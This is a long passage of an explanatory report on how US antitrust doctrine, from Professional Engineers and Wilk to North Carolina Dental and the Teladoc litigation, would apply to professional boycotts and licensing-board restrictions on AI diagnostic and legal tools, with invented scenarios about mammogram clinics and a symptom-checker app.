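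The trial court struck down the ban without determining whether price competition had ever led to bad engineering, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that no such finding was needed. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective work, but he called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already chosen competition and had not invited courts to reconsider that choice trade by trade. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. The same reasoning defeats a natural defence of a boycott against cheap AI, that price competition from programs will drive practitioners to do careless work.

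A group of radiologists might have excellent evidence that a program misses tumours, and a judge would still refuse to accept it as a reason for their boycott. This can look perverse, but people can still act on the evidence in other ways. Each radiologist can refuse to use the program, and each patient can choose a clinic without it. The group can also ask a regulator or legislature for a ban, and the officials who decide will not usually be the program's competitors. However, the program may go on missing tumours while the group waits for a legislature's next session.

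Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, would have left open whether benefits other than increased competition could ever count in a professional rule's favor. He still voted against the engineers because their rule was far too broad. It prevented clients from comparing prices even when they had given every engineer full details of the project. The majority left a smaller opening, for ethical rules that regulate competition and help it work, such as a narrow rule against deceptively low bids.

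The Justice Department soon used the Sherman Act against bar associations that had obstructed non-lawyers. The American government's paper for the OECD's *Disruptive Innovations in Legal Services* (2016) describes a case from Allen County, Indiana, where title insurance companies wanted to certify who owned a property. The local bar association passed a resolution requiring a lawyer to examine the records, and induced banks to insist on it. The department won a judgment against the association in 1980. In 1981 it obtained an order that stopped a New York bar association from restricting the trust and estate services that companies could offer in competition with lawyers.

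The Allen County resolution closely resembles a modern sign-off rule. If a bar association persuaded banks to refuse any AI-drafted document that a lawyer had not reviewed, the association would be open to the same objection.

### Dentists who withheld x-rays

By the 1970s, some dental insurers would pay only for the least expensive adequate treatment. They asked dentists to send x-rays with their claims so that reviewers could check the diagnosis. The Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85 percent of the state's dentists belonged, asked its members to pledge to refuse. When the association grew nervous about antitrust liability, some dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists to keep refusing. The new group called itself a union, hoping to escape the antitrust laws. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around one town and about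 two-thirds of the dentists around another.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, ordered the Federation to stop. The Federation argued that insurers who relied on x-rays might misjudge what a patient needed, but the FTC found no evidence that this would lead to inadequate care. The Federation's motives also did not look purely clinical, since one of its founders had told dentists in 1974 that they were fighting "an economic war" and that "the name of the game is money."

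In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC and rejected the Federation's argument about quality of care. The FTC did not have to define the market precisely or prove that dentistry had become more expensive, because insurers had failed to get a service they wanted. The Federation also claimed to be carrying out a state policy against insurers' use of x-rays. The Justice Department argued that enforcing any such policy was up to state officials, and the Court held that private collusion is immune only if the state actually supervises it.

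Insurers can now use software to check x-rays and records for unnecessary treatment. If an association's members agreed to withhold records from that software, they would be repeating the Federation's boycott almost exactly. The case also shows that a small group can break the law if it dominates one town.

### The boycott of chiropractors

The AMA did persuade one court to consider a defence based on the welfare of patients. Chiropractors treat back pain and other complaints mainly by manipulating the spine, and many doctors thought their theories were nonsense. In 1963 the AMA formed a Committee on Quackery, and three years later its governing assembly labelled chiropractic an unscientific cult. Principle 3 of the AMA's ethical code forbade doctors to associate professionally with unscientific practitioners, so the label meant that a doctor could not refer patients to a chiropractor, accept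 patients from one, take x-rays for one, share a practice with one or teach at a chiropractic college. The main hospital accreditation body adopted the same ban at the AMA's urging.

Judge Manion (1990), in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, quoted an internal AMA memorandum that gave the goal as "the containment of chiropractic and, ultimately, the elimination of chiropractic." The AMA committee failed, and chiropractors eventually had licences in all fifty states. But some had to buy their own x-ray machines because hospitals and radiologists would not serve them. Chiropractors as a group earned less than podiatrists and optometrists, and their incomes rose sharply between 1978 and 1980, while the AMA was relaxing its boycott.

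Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976. A jury found for the AMA, but in 1983 the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered a new trial because the jurors had been free to consider the public interest in general. The appeals court replaced this with a narrower patient-care defence. If the chiropractors proved that the boycott restricted competition, the AMA would have to prove four things:

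1. It genuinely cared about scientific method in the treatment of its doctors' own patients.
2. This concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was the dominant motive for Principle 3 and for the steps taken to enforce it.
4. Nothing less restrictive of competition could have adequately met the concern.

At the second trial, Judge Susan Getzendanner had doubts about the AMA's sincerity but accepted the first point, partly because the AMA had also campaigned against other unscientific treatments, such as a cancer remedy called Krebiozen. She also accepted the third point, despite evidence of economic motives.

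The AMA failed on the second point. Its committee had plenty of material suggesting that all chiropractic was unscientific, but it also had evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than doctors did, and its members were not open-minded about that evidence. The AMA's own evidence suggested that boycotting the whole profession became unreasonable at some point during the boycott. On the fourth point, the AMA offered no evidence that milder measures, such as educating the public, would have been inadequate. Manion and his colleagues upheld both findings, and neither court decided whether chiropractic was scientific.

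The second point would cause particular trouble for a boycott of AI tools, because the tools change quickly. An association might have good evidence against a program released in 2024 and none against its successor in 2026. It would have to keep testing new versions and lift the boycott when the evidence no longer supported it, which the AMA was very slow to do.

Other courts may not accept the defence. The chiropractors argued that the Supreme Court had implicitly rejected it in decisions since 1983. Manion conceded that later decisions might cast doubt on it but left the question open because the AMA had lost anyway. The chiropractors' victory was also slow and limited. They dropped their damages claim just before the second trial and won an injunction that mainly required the AMA to publicise the order. The appeals court upheld the injunction 14 years after they had sued.

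### When customers cannot judge quality

The AMA also made an economic argument in *Wilk* that resembles Akerlof's account of the used-car market. It argued that patients can't judge medical quality, so doctors gave them useful information by not associating with chiropractors. The AMA's economist had neither conducted nor read any studies of whether patients received this information, and Getzendanner dismissed his theory as speculative.

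The Supreme Court was more receptive to a related argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, whose ethical code forbade false or misleading advertising. The FTC found that in practice the association also stopped dentists from advertising honest discounts and making claims about quality. A lower court upheld the FTC's decision after an abbreviated analysis because it considered such restrictions obviously harmful. The justices voted five to four to send the case back for a fuller inquiry. The majority reasoned that patients have trouble checking what dentists say about themselves, so the restrictions might plausibly have improved competition by protecting patients from misleading claims, or had no effect on competition. The lower court then decided that the FTC had not proved its case.

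The decision is consistent with the engineers' defeat because the dentists claimed that their rule made competition work better, while the engineers claimed that competition itself was dangerous. An association that limited how members could advertise AI diagnosis, for instance by banning the slogan "more accurate than any doctor", could make the dentists' argument. To rebut it, the tool's maker would probably have to pay economists to study the market, which a start-up may not be able to afford. A fuller inquiry can therefore help a profession even when its rule would eventually be struck down.

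### Writing the standard that excludes a rival

Professionals may restrict AI tools through a technical standard instead of an ethical code. The closest precedent concerns electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with few changes. Until the 1980s almost all conduit was steel. In 1980 Indian Head began selling plastic conduit, which it described as more pliable, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. It asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the next edition of the code, and an expert panel agreed.

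The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the country's largest maker of steel conduit met with other steel companies and sales agents and agreed to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 new members, including the wife of a sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

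The safety question was real, because burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe, and that it had not broken the association's rules. The jurors still held it liable and set Indian Head's losses at $3.8 million, which the law tripled to $11.4 million. The association approved plastic for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, so the vote had protected the steel companies for a few years.

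Governments routinely adopted the code, so Allied claimed petitioning immunity, which protects people who ask the government for a law. The justices rejected the claim by seven votes to two. They held that a private association does not become a legislature just because legislatures copy its work, and that Allied had helped make the association's decision as well as argue for it. The dissenters thought the immunity should protect people who take part in writing such codes.

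The majority described how an association can set standards lawfully. The association should rely on objective expert judgement and have procedures that prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result. A company may still present accurate evidence against a rival's product to such an association.

If a medical association wrote a standard for diagnostic AI, hospitals and insurers might refuse to buy any tool that failed it, as many electrical inspectors refused to use products outside the code. The association would not need to pack a meeting if all its voting members were doctors whose income the tools threatened. But the steel companies' conduct was unusually blatant, and the justices called the case "close to the line". The damages also covered only the harm that the code itself did in the market, so if a state copied a biased AI standard into its statutes, the maker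 of an excluded tool might have no claim for sales lost because of the statute.

### A boycott of clinics that use AI

Suppose a state medical association represents 8,000 of the state's 10,000 doctors. A clinic starts using a program to read mammograms and charges $80 for a reading that costs $200 elsewhere. The association adopts an ethical rule that forbids its members to work for, refer patients to, or accept patients from any clinic that uses diagnostic AI.

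After the 1943 case and *Goldfarb*, its members' profession would not exempt them from antitrust law. A court might treat the rule as a boycott that is illegal per se, but *Wilk* suggests that it would apply the rule of reason because the rule is part of a code of medical ethics. The clinic would then have to show harm to competition. If it could not hire a radiologist, or if surgeons refused to see women whose scans looked suspicious, it could cite those facts as evidence of harm, as the FTC did in Indiana.

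The association would probably argue first that the program misses cancers and that cheap readings put women in danger. *Professional Engineers* rules out that justification. The association would do better to argue that women can't tell a clinic where a doctor checks the program's readings from one where nobody does, and that the rule protects them from being misled. After *California Dental*, a court might take this argument seriously, but the association would need evidence that women are confused, and a rule against misleading advertising would address the confusion without cutting off the clinic.

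That leaves the patient-care defence, if the court recognises it. The association might prove that its concern was sincere, and perhaps that it was the main motive, unless its minutes were full of complaints about the $80 price. It would struggle to show that the concern was reasonable for every tool the rule covered. The rule applies both to programs that have matched radiologists in good trials and to programs that nobody has tested, just as the AMA's boycott covered both chiropractors who treated bad backs and those who claimed to cure much else. The association would also have to explain why it could not test the programs and publish the results, or advise members to check the readings. On these facts it would very likely lose.

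The association could pursue much the same end lawfully. Any doctor could decide alone to stop referring patients to the clinic. The association could publish a study of the program's errors, or ask the legislature to ban its use, even if it mainly wanted to protect its members' fees. It could ask the FTC for advice before acting, as the AMA and the Chicago Medical Society did about a plan for doctors to review one another's fees. The agency thought that plan was unlikely to break the law. If the state's licensing board adopted the boycott rule instead, and practising doctors cast most of the votes, a court would have to decide whether the board was immune before it considered any of these arguments.

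## When is a licensing board immune, and what counts as active supervision?

American antitrust law largely does not apply to states, so a licensing board that forbade doctors to work with clinics that use AI would argue that it is part of the state. Whether that is true depends on who sits on the board and whether any official without a stake in the outcome reviewed its decision.

### Raisins and wine

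In 1940, almost all the raisins eaten in the United States came from a single zone in California. That year a state programme let growers there sell only 30 percent of their standard raisins freely. The rest went into pools that a committee controlled, and the price growers received rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more. A grower and packer named Brown had contracted to sell more than 760 tons of that year's crop, and he sued because the programme would have stopped him from fulfilling his contracts.

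In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court assumed that this scheme would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had run it as a private cartel. It upheld the programme because nothing in the Act suggested that Congress had meant to stop a state from carrying out its own legislature's policy. The decision began state-action immunity, the rule that US antitrust law does not reach a state's own decision to limit competition. The Court added that a state cannot protect private firms just by authorising them to break the Act.

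Even in *Parker*, it was not obvious whether the growers or the state had made the decision. Ten growers could petition for a programme, and 65 percent of growers had to consent to it. But a state commission, with eight of its nine members appointed by the governor, had to hold public hearings and make economic findings before it could approve the programme, and it could change the terms before approving it.

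Under California's wine law, producers and wholesalers filed their prices with the state, and a wholesaler who sold for less could be fined or lose its licence. No official checked whether the prices were reasonable. In 1978 the state charged a distributor, Midcal Aluminum, with selling 27 cases of wine below the filed prices. The Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) set two conditions for immunity when someone other than the state itself restricts competition. The first, clear articulation, requires the state to have expressed a policy of displacing competition. The second, active supervision, requires a state official who is not a competitor to review the substance of the decision and have the power to veto or change it. The wine law met the first condition because the legislature clearly intended to fix prices, but it failed the second.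 Justice Lewis Powell described the arrangement as private price-fixing under a "gauzy cloak of state involvement".

### What the legislature must have said

Legislatures rarely say that they want to displace competition, so courts have to infer it from the powers legislatures grant. In *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), four Wisconsin townships wanted the neighbouring city to treat their sewage, but the city would do so only for areas that agreed to join it. The Supreme Court held that state law had to authorise the city to refuse service, with a restraint on competition as a foreseeable result, but did not have to order the conduct.

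The justices also excused the city from active supervision, because there is little danger that a city is taking part in a private price-fixing scheme. In a footnote that licensing boards could cite for the next thirty years, Powell added that a state agency probably would not need supervision either, though the Court did not have to decide that.

*FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013) made clear articulation harder to show. Georgia law let local hospital authorities buy hospitals, and Albany's authority used this power to put the city's two hospitals under common control. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a general power to buy hospitals is not a policy in favour of monopoly. FTC staff (2015) quoted the case's test in guidance for state officials, under which the loss of competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power the legislature granted.

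A board would probably meet this condition if it enforced a ban on unlicensed diagnosis against an AI tool, because licensing ordinarily keeps out people without a licence. The tool's maker could reply that a legislature that passed the law decades ago had no policy about software. A board would be less likely to meet the condition if it used a general power to "regulate the profession" to set a minimum price for AI-assisted scans, because a power to regulate doctors does not ordinarily lead to fixed prices.

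### What a supervisor must do

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. In 1973 he turned down a partnership in the Astoria Clinic, whose doctors made up most of the hospital's staff, and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away instead of to him. One partner chaired the state medical board's committee that investigated Patrick and drafted the board's letter of reprimand, which the board retracted after Patrick went to court. Another clinic surgeon then asked the hospital's medical staff to review Patrick's right to practise there, and its executive committee recommended ending it. A jury awarded Patrick $650,000, which the trial court tripled as the law required.

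An appeals court reversed the verdict. It accepted that there was substantial evidence of bad faith but held that the doctors were immune because Oregon law required hospitals to review their doctors' work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). The clinic's doctors argued that the state's Health Division, medical board and courts supervised these reviews. But the Health Division could check only whether hospitals had review procedures, and the medical board only received reports of the outcomes. The courts, if they could hear such cases at all, would have asked little more than whether the procedure was reasonable and some evidence supported the result. No official could overturn a decision for conflicting with state policy.

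The doctors also argued that reviews by colleagues protect patients, and that fear of antitrust suits would stop doctors from taking part. Justice Thurgood Marshall told them to take this argument to Congress, much as the Court had told the engineers ten years earlier.

Four years later the justices considered a case in which state officials had the power to intervene but barely used it. Title insurers in several states used private "rating bureaus" to set joint fees for searching property records. The bureaus filed their fees with the state insurance office, and the fees took effect unless the office rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days. In Wisconsin, the insurance commissioner asked for information to justify a 1971 filing, and the fees stayed in force even though the bureau didn't supply it until 1978. In Montana, officials let new fees take effect at once on condition that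 the bureau send profit data, and there is no evidence that it ever did.

In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the "mere potential for state supervision" is not enough for immunity. The party claiming immunity must show that state officials took the steps needed to determine the specifics of the restraint. A rule against AI tools that took effect only because nobody in the governor's office objected within 30 days would not meet this standard.

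Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states told the justices that they did not want a lenient test, though one might seem more respectful of the states. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that states regulate many things without wanting to permit cartels, and that a broad immunity would make them responsible for restraints they had never chosen. He wrote that judges should ask "not how well state regulation works" but whether the state itself made the decision.

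### The dentists of North Carolina

All of these restraints came from private firms or a city. It was still unclear whether a state agency run by practitioners was more like the title insurers or more like Eau Claire.

North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*. The state's dentists elected the six dentists, its hygienists elected the hygienist, and the governor appointed the consumer. Dentists had been whitening teeth since the 1990s. From about 2003, salons and kiosks in shopping malls offered the service more cheaply, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. A dentist on the board led the investigation, and the hygienist and the consumer took no part.

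The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to teeth-whitening businesses and the manufacturers of their products, according to the law firm Horty Springer's summary, *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. F.T.C.* The letters relied on the board's view that whitening was dentistry and that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The state's dental statute did not mention whitening, but it reserved the removal of stains from teeth to dentists, so the board's reading had some basis. The board also encouraged mall operators to remove whitening kiosks and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its own licensees. The non-dentists stopped offering whitening.

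The FTC brought a case against the board in 2010. It found that the board had driven out competitors and that the evidence suggested the cheaper service was safe. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, as the FTC noted in its *Brief for the Respondent*, the board no longer contested the finding that it had harmed competition. It argued only that it was a state agency and therefore immune.

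On February 25, 2015, the justices rejected this argument six to three, with Kennedy again writing for the majority. He held that a board needs active supervision to be immune if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active market participants, meaning that they work in the occupation the board regulates. The state's formal label for the board does not determine whether it needs supervision. When a state lets such people decide who may enter their own market, he wrote in a passage that SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* quotes, "the need for supervision is manifest." He thought that professional standards and private interests can blend in ways that even the members find hard to notice, and he did not accuse the dentists of lying about safety.

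North Carolina had officials who might have supervised the board, but the board used no procedure that would have involved them. A state commission would have reviewed a formal rule on whitening, and a judge would have decided whether whitening was dentistry if the board had sued a kiosk owner. The board instead sent letters, which no outside official reviewed.

The board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, so the majority had no supervision to assess. Kennedy still named four minimum requirements. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision as well as the procedure. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change particular decisions so that they accord with state policy. The state must actually make a decision, and the possibility that it could have done so is not enough. The supervisor must not be an active market participant.

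### Justice Alito's objections

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He thought the case was simple because antitrust law exempts state agencies and the dental board was a state agency. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before the Sherman Act of 1890, so he saw no reason to think Congress had meant to cast doubt on such boards. He did not deny that the board might have served dentists at the public's expense, but he thought reforming it was up to North Carolina.

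Alito also thought the majority's test would be hard to apply. He asked whether a "controlling number" meant a majority, and what would happen if a minority could block decisions or a chair controlled the agenda. He wanted to know whether dentists who stopped practising while they served would still count as active market participants, and whether the result would change if the members were orthodontists who never whitened teeth.

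Alito's deeper objection was that regulatory capture can take many forms, and checking board members' occupations detects only one of them. A salaried regulator who hopes for a job in the industry may be more biased than a dentist who takes her public duties seriously. Alito called the majority's approach a "rather crude test for capture" and argued that courts should not try to identify capture at all, because it is so difficult to do.

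The majority's rule is a crude test for capture. Carpenter and Moss would treat a board member's income as a motive and demand much more evidence before calling a decision captured. But the majority attached only a limited consequence to that motive. A board of practising dentists is not illegal in itself, and it can keep its immunity if the state reviews its decisions. A rough rule seems easier to defend when it decides which boards need review than when it decides which are guilty. The rule still misses the salaried regulator who hopes for a future job in the industry, whose decisions stay immune without review.

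### What the FTC's staff told the states

State officials asked the FTC for advice, and its staff published guidance eight months after the ruling. It does not bind the FTC or the courts, but it answers several of Alito's questions.

The FTC staff count a board member as an active market participant if she holds a licence from the board or provides any service that it regulates. An orthodontist on a dental board counts even if she never whitens teeth, as does a member who suspends her practice for her term and means to return. It does not matter whether the governor appointed her or her colleagues elected her. A surgeon on a medical board would count in a dispute over an AI therapist, even though the program is unlikely to take her patients.

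Practitioners can also control a board without a majority. The staff describe a board of four lay members and three electricians that needs five votes to pass a regulation, so the electricians can block any regulation. In another example, a simple majority is enough, but the lay members know little about the board's business and routinely defer to the electricians. In a third, the electricians meet separately and arrange for the board to order six contractors to stop work, without the lay members knowing. Allensworth found public seats that had been vacant for years, so some boards with a lay majority on paper probably need supervision too.

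The staff expect a supervisor to gather the facts, judge whether the board's decision meets the standards set by the legislature, and explain its conclusion in writing. In their example, a board wants to reserve teeth whitening for dentists. A state agency notifies dentists, their rivals and the public. It obtains studies of whitening's risks and the training it requires, and compares prices and availability before and after the rivals arrived. It holds a hearing, then approves, rejects or changes the rule and gives its reasons. If the board has already held a proper hearing and collected good data, the agency may use that material. The agency must finish its review before the restriction takes effect.

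The guidance also describes arrangements that would fail:

| Arrangement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Practitioners of the same occupation control the supervising body | A supervisor who is not a competitor |
| An official monitors the board and joins its discussions but cannot overrule it | Power to veto or change a decision |
| The secretary of health sits on the board and has one vote among several | Power to veto or change a decision |
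| The attorney general regularly advises the board | A decision by the state |
| An independent agency has a veto but approves whatever it receives after a cursory look | A real review |
| An independent agency checks only that the board followed the required procedure | A review of the substance |

The staff write that disciplinary action against a single licensee will usually have only a trivial effect on competition, while a pattern of such actions may have a substantial one. That makes sense for an electrician who does poor work, because hundreds of others remain. But if suspending one doctor is enough to keep a state's other doctors from using an AI program, the program's maker would have to persuade a court to look beyond the single case.

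The staff thought states should generally leave their boards subject to antitrust law and let them restrict competition only to prevent a credible risk of harm. A state can also avoid conflict with antitrust law by giving a board only an advisory role or by appointing members with no financial interest in the occupation. Many states changed their procedures after 2015, though not always in ways that would satisfy the four requirements.

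### Supervision added after the fact

Louisiana tried to add supervision while a case was under way. Banks often hire house appraisers through appraisal management companies, which negotiate the fees. A 2010 federal law requires these companies to pay "customary and reasonable" fees, and Louisiana passed a similar law. In 2013 the Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board, most of whose members were appraisers, adopted a rule on how companies had to calculate these fees. In May 2017 the FTC accused the board of restraining price competition, because the rule stopped companies and appraisers from agreeing on a lower fee.

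Less than two months later, Louisiana's governor ordered state officials to review the board's fee rule and its enforcement. The board then readopted the rule under this oversight and argued that it was now immune. In 2018 the FTC's commissioners rejected that argument. They found that nobody had actively supervised the original rule, and that the new review was also inadequate because the record did not show that an official had gathered the relevant facts and weighed the rule's merits.

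The board sued in federal court to stop the case, and a trial judge paused the FTC's proceedings in 2019. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the board had sued too early and must wait for the FTC's final decision. In 2022 the board settled and agreed to drop the rule, so no court decided whether the governor's arrangements would have been enough.

The case suggests that a state cannot make an old restriction immune by supervising it only after the FTC objects. The state can conduct a proper review and issue a new decision, which would be immune even if it were identical to the old one. An AI toolmaker that defeated an unsupervised ban might therefore be free of it only for the months or years the state took to adopt it properly.

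Delay also harms the maker. North Carolina's dental board began sending its letters in 2006, nine years before the Supreme Court ruled, and the Louisiana case lasted almost five years after the FTC's complaint. A program that a board barred at the start of either dispute would have been obsolete by the end.

### What antitrust law leaves alone

None of these conditions applies to a legislature. If it bans AI therapy by statute, the ban is the state's own act and is immune under *Parker*, no matter who asked for it or how weak the evidence was. The tool's maker may be able to challenge the law on constitutional grounds, such as free speech, but not under the Sherman Act.

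A state's highest court has the same immunity when it acts as a lawmaker for the legal profession. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Arizona supreme court's rule against advertising by lawyers was immune from antitrust law, but struck it down because it restricted truthful speech. Two years earlier, Virginia's lawyers had failed to get immunity for their minimum fees because the bar had set the fees and the state's supreme court had not required them.

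In *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), a man who had failed Arizona's bar examination claimed that the lawyers who graded it had set the pass mark to limit the number of new competitors. Because Arizona's supreme court had the final say on every applicant, the US Supreme Court dismissed his claim without deciding whether it was true. FTC staff list a similar scenario as raising antitrust concerns, in which a board of accountants admits only a small fixed number of new members each year. A rule against AI legal advice is therefore much safer from antitrust law if a state supreme court adopts it than if a committee of lawyers adopts it alone.

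People are also free to ask for laws that hurt their rivals. In the 1950s, railways in Pennsylvania paid for a publicity campaign against trucking companies, partly through groups that looked independent, and helped persuade the governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials. The steel conduit maker later claimed this petitioning immunity, also called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, without success. The doctrine would protect a psychologists' association that lobbied for a ban on AI therapy.

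Petitioning immunity also generally covers lawsuits, except for shams, which are baseless suits brought to burden a competitor with the proceedings themselves. The FTC staff therefore think a dental board may sue someone it has reason to believe is practising without a licence. The same reasoning would protect a medical board that sued a chatbot's maker, as Pennsylvania's did, because a judge decides whether the law covers the chatbot. A small company may still give up because it cannot afford a lawyer, and antitrust law offers no remedy for that unless the suit was a sham.

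A board that loses its immunity has not necessarily broken the law. The FTC staff write that a board may forbid fraud and deceptive advertising without raising antitrust concerns, so an unsupervised board could probably stop chatbots from inventing licence numbers. It could also carry out a statute that leaves it no choice, for example by refusing a chauffeur's licence to someone who has not sent in the diploma the law requires. If it imposed a broader restriction, a court would ask whether the restriction was unreasonable, and the board could use the same defences as a private association.

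It is also unclear who would have to pay damages. The FTC wanted an order against the dental board, not money, so Kennedy left open whether board members can ever owe damages. He noted that states may pay for their members' legal defence and cover any losses. The Constitution limits suits for money against states in federal courts. This may protect a board that counts as an arm of the state, so a company might have to sue the members personally. In 1984 Congress exempted local governments from antitrust damages, but that law does not mention state licensing boards. The uncertainty may discourage good practitioners from serving on boards, and may discourage start-ups from suing because they cannot be sure of recovering even their legal costs.

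### An order to stop a symptom checker

An invented example shows how much depends on the supervisor. A state medical board has nine members, seven of them practising doctors. A company sells a program that asks users about their symptoms, lists likely causes and advises whether to see a doctor. The program costs $8 a month, and a clinic visit costs $150. The board votes that the program is diagnosing illness without a licence and orders the company to stop. The practice act reserves diagnosis for physicians, so a court would probably find clear articulation, although the company would argue that the legislature had no policy on software.

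In the first version, the board's secretary posts the order that afternoon and no other official sees it. Like North Carolina's dentists, the board has no immunity. The company would still have to show that the doctors agreed to restrain competition unreasonably, but a vote that removes an $8 rival from the market is strong evidence of that. If the board argued in its defense that the program misses heart attacks, the engineers' case would count against that argument.

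In the second version, the order needs the approval of the state's health commissioner, a salaried official who has never practised medicine and can veto anything the board does. She receives it on Friday with a one-page summary and returns it on Monday, signed but without reasons. Under *Ticor*, the board must show that she considered the substance of the order, and her signature does not show that, even though she is not a competitor and could have refused. If the company sues, she could write out her reasons then, but Louisiana's experience suggests that they would at best protect a new order.

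In the third version, the final order is immune. The state supervisor holds the board's order back for two months, and the program stays on sale in the meantime. If the board thinks users are in immediate danger, it can ask a judge for an injunction. The supervisor asks the company for its test results and the board for the injuries it knows about. She finds out how long patients wait for an appointment and hears from doctors, users and the company. Her written decision lets the program continue if it sends anyone with chest pain or signs of a stroke straight to emergency care, and it bars the program from naming prescription drugs.

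A complete ban would be immune too if the state official reached it the same way, even if most economists thought it was a mistake. The company could challenge her decision under the state's administrative law or lobby the legislature, and voters who missed the program would know whom to blame. The board's doctors would still have considerable influence, because she is allowed to rely on evidence the board has properly collected. If they chose which of the program's errors went into the file, she could meet all four of Kennedy's requirements and still see the program much as they do.

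## What happened when boards acted against earlier technology?

Licensing boards dealt with software and remote services for years before chatbots could draft a contract or discuss a symptom. Five disputes from that period show what the regulators feared, what evidence they had and how each dispute ended. No court gave a final ruling on whether any of these regulators had broken antitrust law.

### Doctors on the telephone in Texas

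Teladoc sells employers a subscription that lets their staff talk to a licensed doctor by telephone at any hour. The doctor reads the patient's medical history online, calls back and can prescribe some drugs, though not narcotics. According to *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2015), a consultation typically cost $40, compared with $145 for the average visit to a doctor's office and $1,957 for the average emergency room visit.

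A 2003 Texas Medical Board rule required doctors to make a diagnosis before prescribing, using "acceptable medical practices such as" a patient history, a physical examination and laboratory tests. In June 2011 the board wrote to Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. Teladoc alleged that Texas doctors had prompted the letter by complaining about the competition. It sued in state court and won a temporary order the next month. In December 2014 a state appeals court held that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including", and so had changed its rule without following the required procedure.

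In January 2015 the Texas Medical Board issued an emergency rule that required an in-person examination. A state judge blocked it because he found no imminent danger to the public. In April the board adopted the same requirement as a permanent rule, and Teladoc sued in federal court, two months after the Supreme Court had ruled against North Carolina's dental board. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the permanent rule on May 29, five days before it would have taken effect.

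On safety, the board argued that doctors diagnose less accurately by telephone. It submitted sworn statements from doctors, one of whom described a patient with ear pain. A Teladoc doctor had prescribed antibiotic ear drops, but a physical examination later showed a sinus infection. Pitman called this evidence anecdotal. Teladoc also had anecdotes, including one about a patient whose Teladoc doctor recognised the early stages of a heart attack and sent him to an emergency room.

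The board also cited a study of Teladoc's use by a large public employer in California, saying it had found that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, replied that these were hypotheses from its introduction. The data showed follow-up care after 6 percent of Teladoc calls, 13 percent of office visits and 20 percent of emergency room visits. These figures didn't support the board's claim, though they don't prove that telephone care was better, because people with minor complaints are probably more likely to use it. The board itself had cited the study as finding that Teladoc's users were younger and healthier.

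Pitman treated better medical care as something that could count in the rule's favour, but found little reason to think the rule would improve care. Teladoc's doctors already had to meet the same standard of care as every other Texas doctor, and the board could discipline them if they didn't. The board also objected that doctors on the telephone couldn't use visual cues, but Teladoc had stopped offering video consultations in Texas because of rules the board adopted in 2010.

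When it opposed the injunction, the board had chosen not to claim immunity or dispute that its members had acted together, so the May ruling left both questions open. Later that year it claimed immunity, arguing that the courts and the legislature supervised it. Pitman rejected this in a second order in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), because neither could veto or change the board's rule on policy grounds. Texas courts could strike down a rule only if it exceeded the board's legal authority. A legislative committee could send the board a statement opposing a proposed rule but could not block it. The legislature also periodically reviewed whether the board should continue to exist, but the last review had been in 2005 and the next was due in 2017.

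The board appealed, then dropped the appeal in October 2016, as JD Supra reported. The legislature settled the dispute the next year with a law that, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), removed the board's power to require a face-to-face consultation and forbade boards to set a higher standard for remote care than for in-person care. The law also addressed one of the board's more reasonable concerns, which was that only about a third of Teladoc's patients had agreed to have their records sent to their regular doctor. It requires remote doctors to send a report to the patient's regular doctor within 72 hours, if the patient has one and consents.

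Texas was the last state to give up such an in-person requirement, and companies like Teladoc had lobbied hard for the change, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc drops lawsuit against Texas Medical Board following amended telemedicine regulations*. According to the lawyer Semko, Teladoc dropped its suit on November 29, 2017, almost six and a half years after the board's letter.

### A website that fills in legal forms

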